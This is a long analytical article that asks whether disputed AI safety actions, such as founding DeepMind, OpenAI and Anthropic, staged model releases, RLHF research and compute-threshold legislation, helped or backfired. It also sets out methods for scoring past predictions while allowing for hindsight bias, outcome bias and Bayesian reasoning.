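# Did disputed AI safety actions help or harm? The record on founding labs, staged release, publicizing capabilities and compute thresholds

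## The four disputed actions, and how to score a prediction afterwards

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. People have founded companies, held back software, published research and lobbied legislatures for this purpose. Others, often with the same worries and much the same information, warned at the time that these actions would make AI more dangerous, and enough time has now passed to check many of those warnings.

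OpenAI is the standard example of a lab founded for safety reasons. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. Supporters thought that a careful developer at the front of the field could study the strongest systems and set standards for the rest. Critics thought that one more well-funded developer would mostly give the others a reason to hurry.

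Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, so that people can study the risks between steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a text-writing model, in February 2019. The delay might give defenders time to prepare, but it might also shut out the independent researchers best placed to find the model's faults and lead everyone else to think the model was worth copying.

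A third kind of action is publishing or publicizing what AI can do and how to make it do more. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. This looks like safety research because it gets models to do what people want, but it also helps companies make products that people will pay for, and the money speeds up development.

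Another disputed action is campaigning for laws triggered by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed safety duties on developers who used more than a certain amount. Supporters wanted to regulate the few largest developers before their models did damage. Some opponents expected the bill to measure the wrong thing, others expected it to burden careful firms most, and others expected a backlash that would leave AI less regulated than before.

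The main dates from 2010 to December 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the laboratory |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers publish their RLHF paper |
| February–November 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
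| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the largest models |
| October 2023 | A US executive order sets a compute threshold for reporting to the government |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act, which also contains a compute threshold, enters into force |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs a narrower successor, SB 53 |
| 2026 | Anthropic restricts its model Claude Mythos to selected users |

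People in AI safety commonly suspect that safety work adds to the danger it is meant to reduce. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* counts the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the most notorious case, since people worried about safety contributed, to varying extents, to all three. It also lists RLHF, activism that turns people against the cause, and badly designed regulation. It nevertheless estimates, very tentatively, about a 60% chance that AI safety efforts overall have done more good than harm so far.

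### What it means to help or to backfire

An action's *net effect* is the sum of its good and bad consequences, compared with what would have happened without it. What would have happened without it is the *counterfactual*. As a subtraction:

net effect = (how things went with the action) − (how things would have gone without it)

Nobody ever observes the second term, which is what would have happened without the action. Conditions before the action can't stand in for it, because some of the later change might have happened anyway. AI models became far more capable after 2015, and they would have become more capable without OpenAI too, though people disagree about how much.

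In some fields, researchers can estimate the second term by experiment. "Scared Straight" programs take teenagers on prison visits to frighten them away from crime. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* reviewed nine trials, run in the United States between 1967 and 1992, that assigned 946 young people, more or less at random, to a program or to no program. The untreated group stands in for the counterfactual. In the pooled results of the seven trials with usable official records, the visits multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 40 in 100 untreated teenagers went on to offend, about 53 in 100 of those who made the visit would do so.

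A *backfire* is an action that worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. The term is narrower than "bad net effect". If a law made AI accidents rarer but gave two or three companies a dangerous amount of power, someone could judge it harmful overall even though it hadn't backfired. An action can also backfire because it succeeds. The researcher Wei Dai, whom *Quotes* excerpts in a collection of such arguments from late 2025, distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and officials can easily see from those they can't. Leaders will tend to hold a model back while a visible problem remains unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems nobody in charge has noticed.

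*Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an action's net effect is good or bad. Someone who expects a law to reduce the number of reckless releases, but doesn't know whether by 5% or 50%, is uncertain only about the size of the effect. Not knowing whether the law will reduce or increase that number is worse, because more effort in the same direction might do more damage.

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview of October 2025, Rob Wiblin asked whether a well-defined safety project is more like 60/40 to do good or more like 51/49. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, said that for anyone trying to improve the very long-run future, the odds are "worse than 51/49". Even research on keeping AI systems honest could draw people away from a different approach that would have worked, or persuade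 them that the problem was solved when it wasn't. It could also help a small group of humans use obedient AI to seize power.

In the same conversation, Karnofsky accepted that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the time span shrinks from billions of years. So it can still be worth asking whether a particular release policy did good over five years, even for someone who thinks its effect on the far future is unpredictable. Another qualification was that doubling *every* safety project at once would probably beat 51/49, since individual errors partly cancel.

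Some disputes about whether an action helps or harms are really disputes about how likely a risk is. Keeping advanced AI in few hands makes loss of control less likely, on the usual argument, and makes abuse of power by those few more likely. In another exchange that *Quotes* reproduces, Wiblin points out that well-informed people put the chance of catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Two people with different estimates could agree on everything a policy would do and still disagree about whether it helps.

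### Scoring a prediction

The prediction "This will start a race" is hard to mark right or wrong. A race here means competition in which developers move faster or take less care because they fear being overtaken. Scoring the prediction starts with splitting it into smaller claims. For example, a hypothetical critic might predict that a new safety-minded lab will start a race, and that within three years the older labs will double their spending and cut their testing.

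| Part | What to check in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Direction | Did spending go up and testing go down? |
| Timing | Did it happen within three years? |
| Size | Did spending double, or rise by a tenth? |
| Who acts | Was it the older labs, or some company the critic never thought of? |
| What would have happened anyway | Would the older labs have done the same if nobody had founded the new one? |

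Each part is judged separately, and the judgements together give one of four verdicts. A prediction *held up* if the direction was right and the rest was close enough. It *held up in direction but was wrong in timing or size* if, say, spending doubled in six years instead of three. It *failed* if things went the other way or didn't happen in any reasonable time. A prediction that named the wrong actor also failed, but only if its reasoning depended on that actor. For example, if a critic predicted that frightened incumbents would race, but the older labs stayed calm and a newcomer raced instead, that prediction failed, though a looser prediction of "more competition" might survive. The fourth verdict is *cannot be told*, usually because of the fifth part of the table.

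That fifth part needs care because many predictions combine a claim about events with a claim about cause. We can check "Spending will double" against published accounts. "The new lab will *cause* spending to double" is a claim about the lab's net effect, so judging it also requires an estimate of what the older labs would have spent anyway. A prediction can therefore be correct as a forecast but impossible to judge as a claim about cause. Critics and founders both have an interest in blurring this distinction. They may agree on the facts of the race that followed, but critics blame the new lab for it while founders say it would have happened anyway.

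Forecasters who grade themselves in public have run into smaller versions of these problems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its review from February 2026, put actual progress at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, so the direction was right but the timing was wrong. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, so the result depends partly on how the scores are combined. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48% counting only full hits and 57% with half credit for partial ones. Neither percentage shows what the partial hits got wrong, which is a reason to keep the verdicts in words.

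*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also sets a precedent for admitting that the evidence isn't in. It marks eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the approach of human-level AI: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. For each verdict, it lists in advance the evidence that would reverse it. It would be worth doing the same for "cannot be told", because otherwise that verdict becomes a way to avoid conceding anything.

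### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

None of this helps if the scorer misremembers the prediction. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This is called hindsight bias, and *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counted more than 800 scholarly papers featuring it.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the founding experiments, which date from 1975. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence reporting a different outcome as true, so three of the four had false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given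 the passage.

In all 24 comparisons, across four events and six runs of the experiment, people who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, English-speaking students who were told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Reports of an outcome raised people's estimates more when that outcome had seemed less likely beforehand.

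Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more important to students who thought the British had won than to those who thought they had lost. Similarly, in old arguments about AI labs, readers treat one remark in a founder's email as the explanation for what followed, and which remark they choose depends on how they think things turned out.

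Telling people to disregard the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when a third group had to guess what students who hadn't been told the outcome had said. The last result is the relevant one for judging past decisions, because the judge also has to guess what people thought before they knew the outcome.

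Later evidence for this well-known effect is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeat studies, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 work. One, from 2021 with 890 participants, succeeded, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The register lists the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. These two have similar titles and reported results, so they may use the same data. The later one, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in the main comparisons, though pooling everything gave a small effect of 0.12. The size of the bias in this kind of task is therefore uncertain. Whatever its size, scorers can easily avoid it by taking predictions from dated documents, in their original words, and never from anyone's recollection.

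*Outcome bias* is a separate error, in which a judge who knows the odds the decision-maker faced still thinks worse of the decision because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate the decisions in 15 short medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points.

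Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes ought to count in judging a decision. Seven said no, but had shown the bias themselves. In a later experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, people also rated a choice lower when the option not taken would have paid more. This effect has held up better in retests than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on the ending.

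Baron and Hershey name two situations in which outcomes are fair evidence about a decision. In the first, the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, so a disaster hints at what those things were. In the second, similar decisions recur, and their results reveal the true odds. The first often applies to AI companies, because they know a good deal about their own models that outsiders don't. The second hardly applies, because there have been so few cases.

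### How much a bad outcome proves

The amount that an outcome should change a judgement can be worked out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a certain action was harmful. A bad outcome then occurs. It had a probability of 0.8 if the action was harmful, and 0.6 if it was not, because plenty of other things were pushing the same way. The new probability that the action was harmful is

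(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.57

Suppose the action was harmful in 50 of 100 such situations, and 40 of those 50 ended badly. Of the other 50, 30 also ended badly. Harmful actions then account for 40 of the 70 bad outcomes, or 57%. A bad outcome therefore raises the probability that the action was harmful only from 50% to 57%, because one was likely even without a harmful action.

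A good outcome would have been stronger evidence. It had a probability of 0.2 if the action was harmful and 0.4 if not, so the belief that the action was harmful would have dropped from 50% to 33%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6, which is the counterfactual again, the chance of trouble without the action. Someone who overlooks how likely that trouble was and uses 0.3 instead will reach 73% and feel that events have more or less settled the matter. A defender who insists that the trouble was bound to come, and uses 0.8 for both probabilities, will learn nothing and stay at 50%. Much of the dispute over the four kinds of action is about this number, which people rarely state.

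Several bad outcomes count as more evidence than one only if they are independent. Three independent outcomes, each with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, would raise the belief from 50% to about 70%. In AI, bad outcomes are seldom independent. One surge of investment can cause faster releases, bigger training runs and less thorough testing, and a critic who treats these as three separate pieces of evidence against the founding of a lab has counted the surge three times.

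## Founding DeepMind and OpenAI as safer developers

Some people who worry about very powerful AI believe that somebody will build it whatever they do, so they start a safety-minded lab or finance one. The lab's mission attracts researchers who could earn more elsewhere, and those researchers attract money. With both, the lab can reach the front of the field and set standards there, or at least keep any single company from owning the technology. But the lab's success also gives its rivals more reason to hurry.

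### How safety circles helped DeepMind

Sebastian Mallaby, Demis Hassabis's biographer, told Ferriss (2026) in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* that a 2009 talk about the dangers of AI "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In Mallaby's account, the speaker, Hassabis's future co-founder Shane Legg, predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would arrive in 2030 and might be impossible to control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg giggled and repeated the question.

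DeepMind's founders met their first big investor, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, at an AI conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, hosted it every year and Thiel paid for it, as the database LittleSis records. Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited. According to *DeepMind and Google*, the lecture he gave there was a pretext for getting one minute with Thiel. He used that minute to talk about chess, and why the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have such different strengths. Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, which Business Insider describes as DeepMind's first significant investment.

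Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune from Skype, also came to the subject through Yudkowsky, after a four-hour conversation in March 2009. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he put money into companies whose work frightened him to "displace money that doesn't care." That reasoning holds only if a company would have raised the same amount without him. Otherwise his investment adds to the total, and the company grows faster. Tallinn joined DeepMind's board, but his fund missed the first round and ended up with only about 1% of the company, according to his comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

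Thiel's investment probably mattered more than Tallinn's, because in 2010 few investors would back a company trying to build general AI. *Book review*, a 2026 discussion of Mallaby's biography, notes that Thiel liked the bet partly because it was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he thought DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. By early 2014 Google, Facebook and Elon Musk had all tried to buy it. So the help from safety circles mattered most in the first two or three years, before DeepMind attracted so much interest from wealthy buyers.

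Google bought DeepMind, though Facebook had offered more, and the founders made safety a formal condition of the sale. TBPN Digest (2026) lists the terms as no weapons applications and an independent oversight committee. Hassabis also hoped to gather the best AI researchers into a single team, so that nobody would need to race. That hope failed within two years, partly because of the oversight arrangement. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX in 2015, heard the company's plans, and then backed OpenAI. Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. The terms of the sale did not hold up well either. DeepMind's campaign for more independence from Google failed in 2021, and in February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

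### The emails that set up OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the founders' correspondence public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects much of it. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world.

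Safety was part of the plan from the beginning. In June Altman called it "a first-class requirement" and suggested that five trustees decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that in October Altman proposed a Safety Board, starting with Musk and himself, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned to write the board's veto into the bylaws and mention it in researchers' contracts.

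The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Musk's testimony that OpenAI essentially came out of a conversation with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for putting human survival above that of AI. Musk also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. His testimony deserves less weight than the emails because he gave it eleven years after the event, while suing his former partners, but both sources show a fear of Google.

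The AI safety community gave OpenAI ideas first and money later. Musk and Altman had read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then led by Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Tallinn offered to fund safety research there but in the end gave nothing.

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers before it had done any research. On the morning of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 the next day. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and he wanted the staff to have "a high sense of urgency". By December 2016 he suspected that making OpenAI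 a non-profit had been a mistake because it reduced people's urgency. Their emails show that OpenAI was racing DeepMind, but they contain no sign that DeepMind took less care in response.

### What supporters and critics expected

Supporters expected OpenAI to counterbalance Google, share its work and, as a non-profit, avoid commercial pressure. In his draft of the launch text, Musk promised research "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", and in his version Altman wrote of spreading the technology "as broadly as possible".

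Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" He objected that openness lets the least careful developer set the pace, because a careless group can use a powerful method the same day a careful group publishes it and skip the safety work. This matters most if AI goes from below human level to far above it very quickly, because nobody would have time to correct a mistake. Alexander conceded that openness is attractive if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, because it keeps anyone from owning the only powerful system.

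Bostrom also argued, in a 2017 paper, that openness could tighten an AI race and leave the leader less time for safety work. To illustrate with invented numbers, a developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend most of that time on safety and still be first. If it publishes everything and its lead shrinks to two months, any longer pause puts its rivals ahead. Bostrom thought openness would probably do good in the near term by spreading the benefits of AI sooner, but he worried about its effect in the last stretch before very powerful systems.

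OpenAI's founders knew about this objection. On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Alexander's essay to Musk and warned that the open approach might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

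### The end of openness

Supporters' forecast that OpenAI would be open proved wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and computing power out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. In August 2025 it released two models for anyone to download, but not its best ones. Sutskever's email shows that the leaders never expected full openness to last, so the mistake was made by people who believed the launch text.

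The verdict on the critics' fear of openness is *cannot be told*, because OpenAI stopped publishing its main methods before its models were powerful enough to test Alexander's argument. An accident or attack would change the verdict if investigators traced it to something that OpenAI had published and that those responsible couldn't have got elsewhere.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google on its current funding. If it kept publishing anyway, he argued, it "might in fact be making things worse", since Google, which OpenAI was meant to counterbalance, could copy any advance and use it at a scale OpenAI couldn't afford.

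### The non-profit and its need for money

Musk had told the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. But the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024). By August 2017, Sutskever and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman thought a single data center might cost $100 million.

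OpenAI's leaders then agreed that it needed a company that could take investment, but they disagreed about who would control it. One proposal would have given Musk 51.2% of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever told him that they had founded OpenAI "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks), and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator. The same dispute over control had earlier set OpenAI against Google. Musk stopped his donations and left in February 2018, having put the lab's chance of success at zero, as Entrepreneur recounts.

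In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. It capped its first backers' returns at 100 times their investment, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that July. The non-profit board kept the legal power to overrule everyone, which was what remained of the "second key".

The board used that power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board. The directors never said that he had ignored a particular danger, and the interim chief executive denied that the dispute was about one, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI was reckless. It is much stronger evidence that a board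 with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive can't use it in practice if the staff are willing to leave and the main investor is willing to hire them.

Safety researchers had begun leaving OpenAI before that, and the largest group founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power.

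In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors but held only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit over the change of course (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict settled Musk's legal claim, but the prediction that the lab would be free of commercial pressure still failed. As Karpathy had foreseen, keeping up with Google cost more than donors would give, so OpenAI could not be a counterweight without taking investors' money.

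### The counterweight and the race

OpenAI became a counterweight to Google, as predicted, and a stronger one than the people who predicted it came to expect. In January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Less than five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's managers panicked.

Google had working chatbots in 2022 but did not release them because it feared their false statements would damage its reputation for reliable information. Hassabis later admitted to Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of such errors than Google had assumed, according to TBPN Digest. Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, and in April 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories under Hassabis. "This is wartime," he told Mallaby around then. Musk founded another competitor, xAI, the same year.

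ChatGPT's release fits the definition of a race even better. *Book review* recounts that OpenAI rushed the product out because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch a similar one. Anthropic had a chatbot but was holding it back to work on safety. So OpenAI, which was founded for safety reasons, moved faster because it feared being overtaken by another lab founded for the same reasons.

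The race that the critics forecast therefore did happen, though nobody had predicted when. Competition for staff began at once, and competition over products began seven years later. But Alexander and Bostrom were only partly right, because they expected openness to cause the trouble. The race grew fiercest as OpenAI was becoming more secretive, and a popular product set it off. People at DeepMind who had wanted a single team came closer to identifying the cause, since they objected to any second lab, open or closed. However, this account of their view comes from Mallaby, who was writing after the event.

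### Would someone else have built it?

Altman's first email already contained the standard defense of founding a lab, that AI is "going to happen anyway". According to this replaceability argument, a founder adds little danger because another company would soon have done the same work. But a founder may still bring the work forward by years, even if somebody was certain to do it eventually. Suppose there was a 60% chance that some other company would have released a chatbot like ChatGPT a year later, and a 40% chance that nobody would have for four years. OpenAI would then have brought the release forward by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 years on average.

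There's good evidence that the research didn't depend on OpenAI. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Facebook and Google were already paying for talent on a scale OpenAI couldn't match. In early 2016 Brockman noted that Facebook had verbally offered one of his colleagues about $1.25 million a year. Anthropic's unreleased chatbot isn't independent evidence, because its makers had learned the work at OpenAI.

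The willingness to bet heavily on large language models and then sell them does seem to have depended on OpenAI. DeepMind underestimated the value of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that after GPT-3 came out in 2020, Google's research head Jeff Dean urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Managers at Facebook turned down similar requests. Hao also writes that Chinese companies and investors began to spend heavily only after ChatGPT showed that the technology could make money.

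Some critics of the labs conclude that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but this is a guess. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable. A reviewer of his book is unconvinced, because so much of its evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started the race for personal reasons. Google's caution in 2022 makes it hard to believe that OpenAI had no effect on when such a product appeared, but the public evidence can't show whether the difference was one year or five. Google's internal launch plans from that year would help a good deal in narrowing that range.

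DeepMind, by contrast, had no obvious replacement, because hardly anyone else was trying to build general AI in 2010. But deep learning took off two years later without DeepMind's help, and by then Google had started its own AI team. Perhaps the largest effect of founding DeepMind was that its sale to Google alarmed Musk and Altman, who went on to co-found OpenAI.

Replaceability also weakens the case *for* founding a lab. If AI would arrive just as soon without a founder's lab, the founder can still do good, but only by behaving better than whoever would have come instead. At OpenAI, the founders' two main safeguards for the lab's conduct, the non-profit form and the second key, failed.

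AI safety researchers disagree about whether founding these labs helped. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 of them for the research organization FAR AI and asked what mistakes their field had made. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because releasing ChatGPT widely gave the public experience of AI and alerted politicians to it. If so, counting only the years lost to an earlier race would miss this benefit.

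Five out of 17 could understate or overstate how common the view was. The interviews were loosely structured, so the other twelve may not have disagreed, and some may never have brought it up. McLean didn't choose a representative sample, and nobody was available from Yudkowsky's institute, long among the most pessimistic groups. Every interview took place after ChatGPT's release, when hindsight would have made a race look more predictable than it was in 2015.

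Tallinn had become pessimistic about his investments by about the same time. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in 2023, after the labs he had funded declined to sign the open letter calling for a pause. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful of them, but wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work.

The argument came up again in 2026, when effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) debated online whether AI safety work had achieved anything. One participant suggested that the strongest criticism of the work was that it had made the AI race start earlier and run faster, by getting future lab leaders interested in AI, introducing DeepMind's founders and boosting OpenAI. The participant admitted they hadn't studied the history enough to say whether this was true, but said that even if it was, it would hardly count against future safety work, since the race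 has already begun.

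## Founding Anthropic to compete and set an example

In 2021 a group of researchers who no longer trusted OpenAI left after a bitter dispute with its executives and started Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had co-led the team that built OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, which Amodei hadn't intended.

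### The plan and the objections

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how founding Anthropic was supposed to make AI safer. Anthropic would build strong models carefully and use them for safety research, which is hard to do from outside an AI company because many worrying behaviors don't appear in small models. It would publish the results for other companies to use. It would also adopt responsible practices and advise governments, and competition for staff and customers would push rivals to match its practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

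Amodei's main example is hiring. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

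Amodei admits that there is a tension in the plan. A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) offers numbers that help to show what is at stake. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

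0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68

Without Anthropic it would be 60%, so founding the company adds 8 percentage points if it changes nothing else. But if one more competitor leaves every lab less time for safety and lowers each lab's chances by more than 8 points, founding Anthropic did harm. If its example makes the other labs more careful, the gain is larger than 8 points. Most of the argument about Anthropic is over whether it raises or lowers its rivals' chances from 60%.

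Some people had doubts from the start. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction. Jaan Tallinn did invest, but he discussed the problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares around that time. Dai and Tallinn described this years later, so their accounts are weak evidence of what anyone predicted. The usual objections were that a new competitor would make other labs hurry, that it would absorb safety researchers who might have worked independently, and that its need for money would lead it to weaken its promises.

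### From holding back to leading

Some early supporters understood that Anthropic would keep its models slightly behind the most capable ones. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in the first round, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Employees later said that this had been a priority for a time but never a commitment.

At first Anthropic behaved as these supporters expected, holding back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022. But by April 2023 it was seeking money for a far more capable model. In the pitch, which TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall.

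Anthropic is also speeding up. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI itself was responsible for about 80% of this acceleration.

The expectation that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier therefore proved wrong. It is harder to say whether the company misled anyone, because nobody has produced a written promise to stay behind. Amodei now argues that a company has more influence when it leads, though he concedes in a footnote that it can still set an example from further back. Mowshowitz thinks this concession undermines the case for leading. If Anthropic could have influenced its rivals from second place, it needed to show that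 the extra influence from leading was worth the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

The fear that another competitor would speed up the race was correct, at least for the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI rushed that release because of a false rumor about Anthropic. Holding Claude back didn't prevent this, because OpenAI was reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do. Nobody can tell how much later a product like ChatGPT would have appeared if Anthropic hadn't existed.

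### What rivals copied

Anthropic's best-known attempt to set an example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic promised to put specified safeguards in place if a model could do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, and applied stricter ones to more capable models.

In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also copied Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate AI filters that block requests and answers about biological weapons. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

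Anthropic can't take all the credit for OpenAI and DeepMind writing responsible scaling policies. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their policies, which gave both companies a reason to write one whatever they thought of Anthropic's. But Anthropic had been recommending such policies to British and American officials, so it may have helped bring about the request.

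The copies were also weaker. One researcher who helped develop the idea wrote in 2026 that OpenAI's and DeepMind's policies were probably the next best after Anthropic's, but substantially less strict about when a company could keep a model in use. Many other companies' versions don't mention withdrawing a model at all. Rivals did follow Anthropic, as forecast, but less than forecast.

Companies can also follow each other in weakening their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic rewrote its policy using similar reasoning.

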